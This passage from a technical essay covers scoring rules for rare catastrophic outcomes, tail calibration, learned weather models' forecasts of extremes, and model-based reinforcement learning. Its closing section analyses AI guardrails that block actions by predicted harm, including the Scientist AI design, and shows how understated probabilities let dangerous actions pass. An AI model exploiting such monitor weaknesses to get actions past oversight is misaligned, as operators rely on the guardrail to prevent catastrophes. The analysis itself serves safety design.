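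Distance between CALM's vectors does not represent severity either. The vectors encode which tokens appear, not what would happen if someone acted on them, so a harmless command and a destructive one could be close together. *Matching Features, Not Tokens* (2026) suggests a way to choose what counts as close. It fine-tunes a language model so that the average features of its text match those of real text. The loss is the squared difference between the two averages, which is twice the excess loss of a kernel score. A developer could include a feature that marks harmful text, but if the true share of harmful text were 0.001 and the model produced none, that feature would add only one millionth to the loss.

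## Can a score concentrate on dangerous outcomes and stay proper?

Judging forecasts only on the cases where a catastrophe happened would reward forecasters who always predict disaster. Developers who care mainly about catastrophes can instead use one of several scoring rules that focus on dangerous outcomes without creating this incentive, but these rules still need data that include such outcomes.

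### The forecaster's dilemma

Suppose each change to a server has a 0.001 probability of causing a catastrophe. One monitor always predicts 0.001, and another always predicts 0.99. On the changes that end in catastrophe, the first monitor has a log loss of 6.9 and the second has a log loss of 0.01. Over all changes, their average losses are 0.008 and 4.6. Anyone who looked only at the catastrophes would pick the second monitor.

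*Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) named the problem. One of its examples is the L'Aquila earthquake, which killed 309 people in 2009. An Italian court convicted six scientists and an official of manslaughter in 2012 for not warning the public, and the supreme court acquitted the scientists in 2015.

They also simulated the problem, drawing each outcome from a bell curve whose centre varied from case to case. The perfect forecaster knew the centre, the uninformed one knew only the overall distribution, and the extremist knew the centre but always added 2.5 to it.

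| Forecaster | Log loss, all cases | Log loss, highest 5% | CRPS, all cases | CRPS, highest 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 1.22 | 2.30 | 0.46 | 0.96 |
| Uninformed | 1.42 | 3.03 | 0.57 | 1.48 |
| Extremist | 5.90 | 1.88 | 2.05 | 0.79 |

The extremist ranks last by a wide margin across all cases but first on the highest 5%. This reversal disappears when outcomes are easy to predict, because the perfect forecaster then predicts the extremes too.

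Multiplying any strictly proper score by a weight that depends on the outcome causes the same distortion as class weights in log loss. In the extreme case, the score counts only catastrophes, with a weight of one for catastrophe and zero for everything else, and the best forecast gives catastrophe a probability of one.

Honest forecasters also look worse than they are when they are scored only on extreme outcomes. *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) gives the example of a shop that runs out of strawberries by midday and checks whether its forecast predicted this. Demand on such days is usually higher than expected, so even a well-calibrated forecast will seem too low. When Lerch and colleagues scored four models of American inflation only on quarters with high inflation, all four seemed better at forecasting a year ahead than the current quarter.

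Selecting cases by the forecast is safe. A developer can examine every change the monitor rated above 1% risk, regardless of the outcome, and check whether catastrophes followed as often as the monitor predicted.

### Conditioning and censoring

Some statisticians call a score that concentrates on one region of outcomes "localized". This sense of the word is unrelated to the locality of log loss.

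Take the five severity levels from the previous section, with true probabilities 0.90, 0.06, 0.03, 0.009 and 0.001. Let the dangerous region A contain the last two, near-miss and permanent data loss, and let q(A) be the total probability that a forecast gives them. The econometricians Diks, Panchenko and van Dijk proposed two focused versions of log loss in 2011:

| | Outcome i in A | Outcome outside A |
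|---|---|---|
| Conditional likelihood score | −ln(qᵢ/q(A)) | 0 |
| Censored likelihood score | −ln qᵢ | −ln(1 − q(A)) |

The conditional and censored scores both remove the reward for exaggerating the probability of danger. The conditional score divides by q(A), so a forecaster gains nothing by moving extra probability into the region. The censored score rewards that extra probability when something dangerous happens but penalizes it when nothing does. It is proper because it is ordinary log loss applied to a shorter list of outcomes (near-miss, data loss and "anything else"). Applied to the simulation by Lerch and colleagues, with the highest 5% of outcomes as the region, it gives the perfect forecaster a loss of 0.164, the uninformed one 0.204 and the extremist 2.205.

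The next table shows the excess loss from three errors.

| Error in the forecast | Log loss | Conditional | Censored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data loss lowered to 0.000001, near-miss raised | 0.0060 | 0.0060 | 0.0060 |
| Near-miss and data loss both lowered 100-fold, no harm raised | 0.0362 | 0 | 0.0362 |
| One percentage point moved from no harm to slowdown | 0.0008 | 0 | 0 |

The conditional score doesn't detect the second error because it depends only on the relative probabilities inside the region, which are still nine to one. A forecaster could give every dangerous outcome a hundredth of its true probability and keep a perfect score. The censored score also depends on the region's total probability, because it uses every uneventful change to check that total.

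If the region contains a single outcome, the conditional score is always zero. *Localizing Strictly Proper Scoring Rules* (de Punder, Diks and colleagues, 2025) gives an example. Jim wins a car if he draws the silver ball from a vase with one silver, two orange and three blue balls. He guesses that the vase holds one silver, four orange and one blue, while his friend Pam guesses two silver, one orange and three blue. Pam's excess log loss is 0.12 and Jim's is 0.32, so Pam's guess is closer to the truth overall. But Jim is exactly right about his chance of winning, and Pam thinks it is twice as high as it is. The censored score gives Jim an excess of zero and Pam 0.07, while the conditional score gives both of them zero.

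A forecast's excess log loss is the sum of three parts: the error in the total probability of the dangerous region, the error in how the forecast divides that total among dangerous outcomes, and the error in how it divides the rest among harmless ones. The conditional score keeps only the second part, and the censored score drops only the third. Censoring therefore removes errors about harmless outcomes that could outweigh the penalty for understating a danger, but it never increases that penalty.

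That can change which model a developer chooses. In the section on small probabilities, log loss ranked a forecast that understated the probability of catastrophe a thousandfold above one that was four percentage points wrong about routine failures. If the region contains only catastrophe, the censored score reverses this ranking, however large the error about routine failures is. The score is then the log loss of a yes-or-no forecast of catastrophe, so it adds nothing for a monitor that already gives a single probability.

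The censored score is non-local in the sense used here because, after a harmless change, it depends on the total probability of all harmless outcomes, including those that did not happen.

### Focusing other rules

Holzmann and Klar extended the conditioning approach to any proper rule in 2017. Their score has two parts. If the outcome is in the region, the chosen rule scores the forecast's relative probabilities within the region. A second proper rule scores q(A), the forecast probability of the region, as a yes-or-no forecast on every case, which restores the information that conditioning discards. If both rules are log loss, the result is the censored likelihood score.

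De Punder and colleagues object that the second rule is an arbitrary addition and can dominate the total score. They instead censor the forecast, merging everything outside the region into one outcome, and then apply the original rule. This preserves the way the original rule measures errors, which is a drawback if that rule is barely sensitive to small probabilities. Under a censored Brier score, the first two errors in the table have excess losses of only 0.000002 and 0.0002. Under Holzmann and Klar's construction, with the Brier score inside the region and log loss for the region's total probability, the excess losses are 0.0002 and 0.036.

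Censoring did well when de Punder and colleagues compared forecasting models for share prices, inflation and temperature. For each score, they listed which of six models a statistical test could not rule out as the best. On average, the lists were 1.8 times as long under conditional scores as under censored ones. When they added Holzmann and Klar's correction with log loss, the ratio fell to about 1.2.

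For numerical outcomes, Gneiting and Ranjan proposed the threshold-weighted CRPS in 2011:

∫ w(t) (Q(t) − Y(t))² dt

As before, Q(t) is the forecast probability that the outcome is at most t, and Y(t) is 1 if the outcome is at most t and 0 otherwise. The weight w(t) depends on the threshold t rather than the outcome, so the score is a weighted sum of Brier scores and stays proper.

Suppose one repair in ten takes 20 hours, the rest take one hour, and the operator cares only about delays beyond ten hours. With w(t) = 1 above ten hours and 0 below, an honest forecast scores 0.1² × 10 = 0.1 after a short repair and 0.9² × 10 = 8.1 after a long one, for an average of 0.9. A forecast that always predicts 20 hours scores 10 after a short repair and 0 after a long one, for an average of 9.

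When the region has a single lower limit, as here, the threshold-weighted CRPS is the same as the censored CRPS. Like the plain CRPS, it barely penalises a forecast for omitting a rare danger. A larger weight multiplies the penalties for common and rare dangers above the threshold by the same factor, so the ratio between them does not change.

### When the scale of disasters varies

An average CRPS gives more weight to forecasts of outcomes that are larger and harder to predict. If one company's outages last ten times as long as another's, the same relative error adds ten times as much to the score. Ólafsdóttir, Rootzén and Bolin (2024), in *Locally tail-scale invariant scoring rules for evaluation of extreme value forecasts*, argue that this is sometimes undesirable. For example, in a region where heavy rain is rare, people build drains for lighter rain, so an accurate forecast matters just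 as much there.

They therefore divide by the forecast's own spread. Let g(x, x′) be the distance between two outcomes, with each stretch of it multiplied by the threshold weight, and let X and X′ be independent draws from the forecast. As a loss, and leaving out constants, their score is

E g(X, y) / E g(X, X′) + ½ ln E g(X, X′)

The second term stops forecasters from improving the score by exaggerating their uncertainty. Multiplying all large outcomes by ten no longer changes the penalty for a given relative error within the tail.

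If the weight is zero below the threshold, the score can improve greatly when a forecast lowers the probability of a disaster that then doesn't happen. Suppose a forecast gives probability q to one particular disaster above the threshold and puts the rest below it. When q is small, the loss is about ½(1/q + ln q) if the disaster happens and ½ ln q if it does not, plus constants. This is half the Itakura-Saito loss and has the same defect. Lowering q from 0.001 to 0.000001 improves the score by 3.5 every time no disaster happens. A weight that is larger above the threshold but never zero avoids this, as long as the forecast has some spread among ordinary outcomes.

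### Few disasters favour the thinner tail

If no outcome in the data reaches the dangerous region, a censored score depends only on how much probability each forecast put there, and the forecast with the least probability there scores best. The threshold-weighted CRPS behaves the same way.

Lerch and colleagues tested this with samples of 100 outcomes from a distribution with a heavy upper tail. They compared a bell curve, whose tail was too thin, with an even mixture of the bell curve and the true distribution. The mixture scores better on average under any proper rule. As they raised the threshold, however, tests based on the censored and threshold-weighted scores favored the mixture less often and the bell curve more often.

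In several of their other comparisons, plain log loss detected the better forecast at least as reliably as the focused scores. This follows partly from the Neyman-Pearson lemma, which shows that if one of two fully specified distributions is true, the most powerful test between them compares their log losses on all the data. De Punder and colleagues prove a counterpart for forecasts specified only inside a region, where the best test compares censored log losses. A focused score is therefore a poor way to get more evidence from a small sample, and is most useful when every candidate model may be wrong about ordinary outcomes and those errors do not matter.

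### A limit on scoring tails

Even with unlimited data, scores are a poor test of how well a forecast describes the far end of a distribution. In *Why scoring functions cannot assess tail properties*, Brehmer and Strokorb (2019) prove that, apart from some technical exceptions, a forecast with the wrong kind of tail can come arbitrarily close to the best expected score under any proper rule, including focused ones.

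The proof mixes a small share λ of a heavy-tailed distribution F into the true distribution G. For any proper rule, the excess loss of the mixture is at most

λ/(1 − λ) × (expected loss of G when F is true − expected loss of F when F is true)

The bracket does not depend on λ, so the excess shrinks to zero as λ does. But for any λ above zero, the heavy tail eventually dominates. If repair times follow an exponential distribution with a mean of one hour, the chance of a repair longer than 100 hours is about 4 in 10⁴⁴. Mixing in 0.1% of a distribution whose chance of exceeding t hours is 1/t² raises that chance to one in ten million and adds at most 0.001 nats to the log loss.

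This theorem covers forecasts that overstate the tail. Understating it is more dangerous and can add just as little to the log loss. Suppose the true chance that a repair takes longer than t hours is 1/t², for t of at least one. A forecast is correct up to 100 hours, but beyond that its tail falls off exponentially, with a mean of another 100 hours. Its excess log loss is 0.00002 nats.

| Repair longer than | True probability | Forecast |
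|---|---|---|
| 100 hours | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 1,000 hours | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 81 million |
| 2,000 hours | 1 in 4 million | 1 in 1.8 trillion |

Moving the switch from 100 hours to 1,000 would cut the excess by another factor of 100, but the tail would still be wrong in the same way.

Ólafsdóttir and colleagues reply that identifying a distribution's tail type is not the only goal. People also want to predict the largest flood of the year or the chance of passing a given level, and proper scores suit these forecasts as well as any other. Brehmer and Strokorb partly agree, since high quantiles and the average loss beyond a quantile are easier to score. An operator worried about repairs longer than 1,000 hours can directly score forecasts of whether a repair will take that long. The theorem is a problem for anyone who extrapolates from a good score to disasters larger than any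 on record. *Distributional Regression with Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) gives the same warning about small differences between its models' average scores.

### Checking the tail directly

*Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts* (Allen, Koh and colleagues, 2024) shows that using several scoring rules together does not avoid the limit. It proposes checking the tail's calibration instead, with two comparisons above a high threshold t.

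One concerns how often outcomes exceed the threshold:

occurrence ratio = number of outcomes above t / sum of the forecast probabilities of exceeding t

If a monitor's forecasts for 100,000 changes predict a total of 20 outages longer than ten hours, but 60 happen, the ratio of actual to predicted outages is 3, so the monitor understates their probability threefold on average.

The other concerns how bad the outcomes are once they pass the threshold. For each outcome y above t, the developer calculates

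(Q(y) − Q(t)) / (1 − Q(t))

This is the forecast probability that an outcome above t would be no larger than y. If the forecasts are right, these values spread evenly between 0 and 1. If too many are close to 1, the disasters are worse than predicted.

A forecaster can pass either the severity check or the occurrence check and still fail the other. If a forecaster gives every dangerous outcome a hundredth of its true probability, the relative probabilities are still correct, so the forecaster gets the severity right but the occurrence ratio wrong. A forecaster who assigns the right set of forecasts to the wrong cases gets the total number of disasters right but underestimates their severity, because the worst disasters happen in cases the forecaster expected to be mild.

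These checks supplement a score's single number by letting a developer see whether the model understates how often disasters happen or how large they are. Allen and colleagues also prove that a model can pass a standard check on the whole distribution and still fail the tail check.

The result depends on the threshold. For the repair-time forecast with an exponential tail, the occurrence ratio is 0.68 at 200 hours, which makes the forecast look too cautious. At 1,000 hours the ratio is 81, but an operator would need about a million repairs to expect one that long. Allen and colleagues describe the choice of threshold as a compromise between reaching the tail and keeping enough data.

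They also recommend repeating the checks within groups of similar cases, because overestimates and underestimates can cancel out in an average. In the earlier example of a model that could not tell dangerous commands from harmless ones, the overall ratio would be 1, but the ratio for the dangerous commands alone would be 100.

### Training on focused scores

Meteorologists have trained models on these scores, mainly to predict strong winds. *Improving probabilistic forecasts of extreme wind speeds by training statistical post-processing models* (Wessel, Ferro and colleagues, 2024) uses simple statistical models to correct a weather service's two-day-ahead forecasts for 124 British stations. The models predict a bell-shaped distribution whose centre and spread depend on the original forecasts and the season.

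They first tried an improper loss, the CRPS multiplied by a weight that increased with the observed wind speed. On days with winds above the 90th percentile, the resulting model's CRPS was 26% better than that of a model trained on the plain CRPS. But it predicted strong winds far too often, and its Brier score for whether the wind would exceed that level was 18% worse. A developer who tested it only on windy days would have missed the problem.

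Training on the threshold-weighted CRPS gave smaller gains. The score above the threshold improved by about 0.8% with the threshold at the 80th percentile and by about 1.3% with it at the 90th. Calibration in the tail also improved, but the models became worse at predicting ordinary winds. With the 90th-percentile threshold, the overall CRPS was 3.64% worse for one type of distribution and 2.85% worse for another.

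A fully flexible model with unlimited data would not face this trade-off, because the true distribution is best under both scores. But these models had only a few parameters, and settings that suited strong winds suited ordinary ones less well. When Wessel and colleagues trained the models on the plain CRPS plus 20 times the threshold-weighted score, the loss in overall performance fell to 1.58% and 1.75%, and for the first type of distribution the models kept nearly all of the gain in the tail.

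The gains also needed a lot of data. Models trained on single stations gained little or nothing on the threshold-weighted score, and higher thresholds required more stations. Even for models trained on many stations, the benefit dropped near the 99th percentile, and a one-in-a-thousand catastrophe is ten times rarer than an event at that level.

More flexible models may avoid much of the loss of accuracy on ordinary outcomes. *Improving Statistical Postprocessing for Extreme Wind Speeds using Tuned Weighted Scoring Rules* (Hakvoort, François and colleagues, 2025) compared simple models with neural networks on Dutch wind data. A simple model trained only on thresholds above 12 metres per second, roughly the 95th percentile, had Brier scores up to about 20% better for very strong winds and about 50% worse for some moderate ones. Neural networks trained with a tuned weight function improved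 above 12 metres per second with no noticeable loss below it.

However, the tuned weight was mild, counting strong winds less than twice as much as calm air, whereas one of the weights chosen for the simple models rose about fiftyfold. When Hakvoort and colleagues gave this mild weight to a simple model, it made almost no difference. The simple model trained only on high thresholds still had the best Brier scores above 17 metres per second, but so few winds were that strong that the comparison is very uncertain.

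## How well do learned weather models and other world models predict extremes?

Weather forecasting is an unusually good area for measuring how a world model's training loss affects its forecasts of extremes, because developers have trained weather models with squared error, diffusion and the non-local CRPS, and the forecasts can be compared with decades of records. The newest models, which predict a range of possible weather, forecast record heat about as often as it happens, whether they are trained with CRPS or diffusion. They still predict tropical cyclone winds that are too weak, and better data has helped more with that than a different loss.

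### How the models work

A learned weather model predicts temperature, wind, pressure and other variables at each point of a global grid, usually with points about 28 km apart. FGN, a Google DeepMind model described in *Skillful joint probabilistic weather forecasting from marginals* (Alet, Price et al., 2025), uses two successive states of the atmosphere to predict the state six hours later. It then uses that prediction as the latest state and repeats the step until the forecast reaches 15 days. Most learned weather models are trained on ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather by the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF).

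Early learned weather models gave a single forecast and were trained to minimise squared error. Newer ones produce an ensemble, a set of possible futures, and the share of members in which an event happens is the event's forecast probability. DeepMind's GenCast generates its members by diffusion. FGN adds random noise inside the network so that each run differs. During training, FGN makes two runs at a time, and the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) is applied to each variable at each place separately.

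### Why squared error smooths extremes

Suppose a storm will bring winds of 40 metres per second to one of two towns, each equally likely, and the other town will have winds of 10. A forecast of 25 for both towns has a squared error of 225 at each. A forecast that places the storm at one town is perfect half the time and has a squared error of 900 at both towns the other half, for an average of 450. A model trained to minimise squared error therefore learns to forecast 25 for both towns, although neither will have winds of that speed.

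ECMWF built two models of similar design with different training objectives. *AIFS-CRPS* (Lang, Alexe and colleagues, 2024) reports that the one trained on squared error lost fine detail as its forecasts went further ahead, while the one trained on a version of the CRPS kept realistic variation even ten days ahead.

In *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026) compared three learned models that give single forecasts (GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and Fuxi) with HRES, ECMWF's high-resolution physics-based forecast. They counted a value as a record if it was more extreme than any in ERA5 for the same place and calendar month from 1979 to 2017. Counting each grid point and time separately, 2020 had 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records. About one case in 1,100 was a heat record, which is close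 to the rate of catastrophe in the server example, although a single heatwave can produce thousands of these records.

The learned models mostly beat HRES on ordinary weather, but HRES had smaller errors on records at nearly all lead times. The learned models forecast too few records and underestimated how extreme they would be. Their errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which the weather broke the old record, as if their forecasts were capped near that record. Zhang and colleagues see this as a failure to extrapolate.

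Smoothing could produce much of the same pattern, and the ranking depends on which score is used. *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (Biegert, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) repeated the comparison for 2022 with a partly different set of models. The table shows its results for heat records.

| Model | Records missed | Forecast records that did not happen | Records forecast per record observed |
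|---|---|---|---|
| HRES | 47% | 65% | 1.52 |
| GraphCast | 70% | 50% | 0.60 |
| Aurora | 73% | 29% | 0.38 |
| Pangu-Weather | 82% | 50% | 0.37 |

HRES generally did best when the score counted only cases where a record occurred, but that comparison is subject to the forecaster's dilemma. At longer lead times, the learned models did better under a threshold-weighted squared error that also counts false alarms. However, when the forecast and the outcome are equally far from the threshold on opposite sides, this score penalizes a false alarm three times as heavily as a miss, whereas for most disasters a miss should be penalized more.

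After separating out calibration errors, Biegert and colleagues found that the models' forecasts contained similar amounts of information about records. *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2026) found that, after recalibration, GraphCast and Fuxi gave the most informative forecasts of extremes in most settings. However, Zhang and colleagues also compared HRES with GraphCast on cases where both forecast a record, which avoids the forecaster's dilemma, and HRES still did better. The ranking is unsettled, but both teams found that the learned models forecast too few records.

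Averaging mutes extremes even when no learning is involved. In *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat*, Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026) averaged the members of ECMWF's physics-based ensemble. When heat records occurred, ECMWF's single high-resolution forecast (HRES) predicted higher temperatures than this average more than 80% of the time and had a much smaller error. A single forecast of the average gives no probability for a record, so a mild average does not show that records are unlikely under the model.

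### Record heat in ensemble forecasts

Wessel and colleagues then compared two learned ensembles, FGN and GenCast, with the physics-based ensemble, using land temperatures in 2022. They used the physics-based ensemble both in its raw form and after a standard statistical correction. The first two columns of results are for forecasts three days ahead, and the last covers lead times from 12 hours to five days.

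| Ensemble | Improvement in Brier score for heat records | Records observed per record forecast | Records hotter than every member |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGN (CRPS) | 24% | 0.97 | 9–17% |
| GenCast (diffusion) | 21% | about 0.95 | 11–21% |
| Physics-based, corrected | 14% | 0.72 | 9–16% |
| Physics-based, raw | (baseline) | 1.48 | 39–45% |

FGN and GenCast forecast close to the right number of records, while the raw physics-based ensemble forecast about a third too few. The corrected ensemble missed as few records as FGN did, but only by forecasting nearly 40% too many.

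CRPS training therefore did not cause FGN to understate record heat, which is somewhat surprising because the CRPS tends to favour forecasts that are too narrow and barely penalises leaving out a rare outcome. But record heat is an easy test. A record is usually only slightly hotter than weather the model has often seen, so a model that learns how temperatures vary will give records some probability. Permanent data loss differs in kind from a slowdown, so a model could learn a great deal about slowdowns without learning that data loss is possible.

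GenCast did nearly as well as FGN using diffusion, whose training rule is local in the broader sense mentioned in the first section, so non-locality does not explain FGN's success either. Both models predict a distribution instead of an average, and that seems to matter more than the choice of proper rule. FGN's small lead may come from its size instead of the CRPS, since it combines four networks of about 180 million parameters each, while GenCast has about 57 million in total.

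*GenCast* (2023) examined rarer heat, above the 99.99th percentile of temperature, which occurs in about one in 10,000 cases. In one scenario, the model's forecasts were worth 1.9 times as much to a decision-maker as those of the physics-based ensemble.

Measurement errors limit what these comparisons can show. For 2022, ECMWF's operational analysis contained 795,818 heat records and ERA5 contained 622,799, but only 317,268 appeared in both. When Wessel and colleagues used ERA5 as the truth, FGN and GenCast lost much of their advantage, and the physics-based ensemble had the better Brier score for records at some times of day.

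The learned models again did better when checked against readings from 5,778 weather stations. Still, about half of the station records were hotter than every member of the FGN and GenCast ensembles, compared with 62–63% for the physics-based ensemble. These misses may be partly because a forecast for a whole grid cell cannot show its hottest spot. The study covers only one year and one variable.

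### Why cyclone winds are still too weak

Tropical cyclones are a harder test. In *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026) evaluated ensemble models on 178 cyclones. FGN predicted the storm's position better than the physics-based ensemble did for about 90% of the 41 storms from 2025 that they could score. But FGN and GenCast both underestimated peak winds by similar amounts at short and intermediate lead times.

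Around cyclones from 2021 to 2023, GenCast's average CRPS was 3–5% lower (better) than that of FourCastNet 3, a model trained with the CRPS. But GenCast underestimated peak winds by more for roughly the first six days of the forecast.

Part of the weakness comes from the training data. ERA5 understates the strongest cyclone winds, and FGN and GenCast produced storms about as strong as ERA5's even after further training on ECMWF's operational analysis. Any proper scoring rule rewards a model for matching its data, including any errors in the data.

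*Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI* (Alet, Andersson and colleagues, 2026) kept the CRPS and improved the training data. Its model, WeatherNext Cyclones, uses the FGN design and also trains on a database of nearly 5,000 observed cyclones, with expert estimates of their position, size and wind speed. At many lead times, the model's CRPS for wind speed was less than half that of the physics-based ensemble or GenCast, even after the team corrected GenCast's weak winds. Three days ahead, its average wind-speed error was 3.75 knots smaller than that of a specialised high-resolution hurricane model. WeatherNext Cyclones was still slightly overconfident in its probabilities for the strongest winds.

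A model that has learned the right distribution can also report a probability of zero for a rare event if its operator draws too few ensemble members. If an event has a probability of 0.001, a perfect ensemble of 50 members has a 5% chance of containing it, compared with 63% for 1,000 members. Alet and colleagues found that the larger ensemble helped most when precautions were cheap relative to the loss they prevent. For users whose precautions cost a thousandth of that loss, 1,000 members gave more valuable forecasts seven days ahead than 50 members did five days ahead.

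### Storms stronger than any in the training data

Testing extrapolation directly requires controlling what a model has seen. In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) trained copies of the model FourCastNet on different versions of the data from 1979 to 2015. One version excluded every moment when air pressure anywhere in the tropics fell below 988 hectopascals. Stronger storms have lower pressure, so this removed roughly every cyclone of Category 3 or above. A control version excluded the same amount of data at random but kept the strong cyclones.

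The models then forecast 20 Category 5 cyclones from 2018 to 2023, with pressures below 970 hPa. Those trained on all the data, or on a random subset of it, predicted the strengthening fairly well, though they made the storms somewhat too weak. In forecasts from the models trained without strong cyclones, the pressure barely fell below 980 hPa. If a forecast began when the storm was already stronger than any in their training data, these models predicted that it would weaken. Yet they did as well as the others on ordinary weather and weak cyclones, so the usual tests would not have revealed the problem.

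Strong storms in other regions helped the models predict Category 5 cyclones only when the same physical processes drove both. When Sun and colleagues removed strong cyclones in just the western Pacific or just the North Atlantic from the training data, the models still predicted many Category 5 storms in that region, though usually less accurately. Storms outside the tropics with equally low pressure did not help, because different physical processes drive them and their winds and pressures are related differently. This supports the earlier point that near-misses are informative about a catastrophe only if the two have similar causes.

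A second study distinguishes smoothing from a failure to extrapolate. In April 2024, the area around Dubai received 60 mm of rain in 12 hours, nearly twice the 33 mm maximum for that area in the models' training data. Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2026) found in *Predicting regional gray swans via translocation* that GraphCast and ECMWF's AIFS forecast more than 50 mm five days ahead. Fuxi forecast only about 25 mm five days ahead but 44 mm one day ahead. Since Fuxi could exceed the training maximum at short range, much of its five-day error probably came from smoothing.

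GraphCast seems to have learned about such rain from similar storms elsewhere. When Sun and colleagues trained it further on data that capped the rainfall of those storms at 30 mm, its forecast for Dubai fell to just above 30 mm. The test shows that GraphCast uses what it learned from other regions to forecast rain in Dubai. It is weaker evidence that GraphCast cannot extrapolate, because training on falsified rainfall could also have suppressed that ability.

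GraphCast also underpredicted the heaviest storms. For five storms that brought at least 90 mm in 12 hours, its five-day forecasts peaked at only 30 to 60 mm, although its training data included a similar storm with 126 mm. That leaves smoothing and the scarcity of such storms as explanations, since the model didn't have to extrapolate.

The three causes need different remedies. Predicting a distribution instead of an average reduces smoothing. A weighted loss can help with scarce extremes, but Sun and colleagues note in the cyclone study that it doesn't help with storms missing from the training data. They suggest adding storms simulated with physics-based models to that data. Their removal experiment covered only FourCastNet, which gives single forecasts, so it does not show how an ensemble model trained with the CRPS would perform. Wessel and colleagues say their own results do not rule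 out the same weakness.

### World models that guide actions

A robot or self-driving car can use a world model to choose actions that change its surroundings, whereas a weather forecast does not change the weather. In model-based reinforcement learning, an agent learns to predict the results of its actions, then uses those predictions to find actions that earn a high reward. *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2020) pointed out that developers train the model to give observed transitions a high likelihood, but the agent uses it to maximise a reward that the training ignored. The survey *A Unified View on Solving Objective Mismatch in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wei, Lambert and colleagues, 2023) reports that a model's predictive accuracy often does not correlate with the quality of the actions it leads to.

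A large error about a rare danger can add very little to a model's average log loss. Suppose braking on ice makes up one in 10,000 of a car's recorded moments and causes a skid half the time, but the car's model puts the probability of a skid at 0.01. This error adds only 0.00016 nats to the average log loss, but any plan that involves braking on ice depends on that probability.

Planning can also turn random errors into consistent underestimates of risk. If ten routes each have a crash probability of 0.001, and a model's estimate for each is independently and equally likely to be ten times too high or ten times too low, the estimates are too high on average. But a planner that picks the route with the lowest predicted risk will choose one whose risk is underestimated 99.9% of the time.

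*Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change* (2025) argues that the mismatch is often acceptable while an agent has a single task, but becomes critical when the environment changes. The agent then needs a model that is accurate in the situations its new behaviour leads to.

Value-aware losses try to correct the mismatch by penalising errors according to their effect on decisions. A simple version gives each outcome i a value Vᵢ and penalises the squared error in the predicted value:

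(Σ qⱼVⱼ − Vᵢ)²

The excess loss is then the squared difference between the forecast's expected value and the true one. Suppose a routine server failure costs $10,000 and a catastrophe costs $1,000,000, so a change costs $1,990 on average. The forecast that understates the probability of catastrophe a thousandfold puts this cost at $1,001. The forecast that is two percentage points wrong about success and routine failure puts it at $2,190. The value-aware loss penalises the first forecast about 24 times as heavily as the second, compared with three times for log loss.

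Like the energy score with β = 2, the value-aware loss is proper but not strictly proper. A forecast of 0.801 for success, 0.199 for routine failure and zero for catastrophe also has an average cost of $1,990, so its excess loss is zero. That forecast would badly mislead an operator deciding whether to buy a backup that protects only against catastrophe. Using the loss also requires someone to put a value on each outcome.

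*Mismatched No More* (Eysenbach, Khazatsky and colleagues, 2021) instead trains the model and the agent's behaviour with a single objective. A classifier learns to distinguish real transitions from simulated ones. The model learns to produce transitions that look real, and the agent learns to avoid situations where the model's predictions look unrealistic. The method performed about as well as earlier ones overall and better on some tasks that require difficult exploration. However, if the classifier has never seen a particular hazard, it cannot learn that the model omits it.

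Developers can also train the model on dangerous transitions more often, but the result depends on how they choose them. If braking on a wet road causes a skid once in 100 times, repeating every example of wet-road braking ten times gives wet roads more weight in training and leaves the skid probability at 0.01. Repeating only the skids ten times raises it to about 0.09, the same distortion that class weights cause. Selecting examples by situation and action, before looking at the outcome, avoids this distortion.

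None of this establishes how much value-aware losses or oversampling improve forecasts of rare hazards in driving or robotics. Eysenbach and colleagues report gains in how well agents perform their tasks, but an agent can perform well on average while its model is badly wrong about a rare crash. To test the forecasts directly, much as in the test for record heat, developers could add up the model's predicted crash probabilities over many situations, including those its own plans lead to, and compare the total with the number of crashes.

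## What does this mean for systems that block actions by predicted harm?

A guardrail predicts the probability that a proposed action will cause harm, and blocks the action if the probability is above a threshold. An understated forecast changes that decision only if the forecast is below the threshold and the true probability is above it. Suppose the threshold is 0.0001, and an agent proposes server changes that each have a true probability of catastrophe of 0.001. If the guardrail's forecast for each change is 0.000001, it allows them all, and the operator should expect about ten catastrophes over 10,000 changes.

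A guardrail's decisions also limit what anyone can learn about its errors. Nobody finds out that a blocked change would have been harmless, and the mistake of allowing a dangerous one usually stays hidden until a catastrophe happens. The operator therefore needs some reason to trust the model's small probabilities in advance.

### The Scientist AI guardrail

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proposes a guardrail as part of a design called Scientist AI. The central component of the design is the Predictor, a neural network that assigns probabilities to statements in ordinary language but has no goals of its own. Each record in its training data is marked as either an established fact or a claim someone made, so the Predictor can learn from a false claim without treating it as true. The training target is the Bayesian posterior,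 the probability that follows from the data and a prior over possible explanations of the world.

Before the system releases an answer, the guardrail uses the Predictor to estimate the probability of a specified harm if the system releases the answer (q₁) and if it withholds it (q₀). It then compares the two in log-odds:

rise = ln(q₁/(1 − q₁)) − ln(q₀/(1 − q₀))

The guardrail treats a negative rise as zero and withholds the answer if the rise reaches a threshold. When both probabilities are small, the rise is close to ln(q₁/q₀), so with a threshold of 2.3 the guardrail withholds any answer that makes the harm at least about ten times as likely.

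Suppose an engineer will make a dangerous server change if the system releases its answer. The posterior probability of catastrophe is 0.001 with the answer and 0.00001 without it. The table shows how errors in the Predictor would affect the decision at a threshold of 2.3.

| Predictor's estimates | If released | If withheld | Rise | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal to the posterior | 0.001 | 0.00001 | 4.6 | Withhold |
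| First understated 1,000-fold | 0.000001 | 0.00001 | 0 | Release |
| Both understated 1,000-fold | 0.000001 | 0.00000001 | 4.6 | Withhold |
| Both understated, with a floor of 0.000001 | 0.000001 | 0.000001 | 0 | Release |

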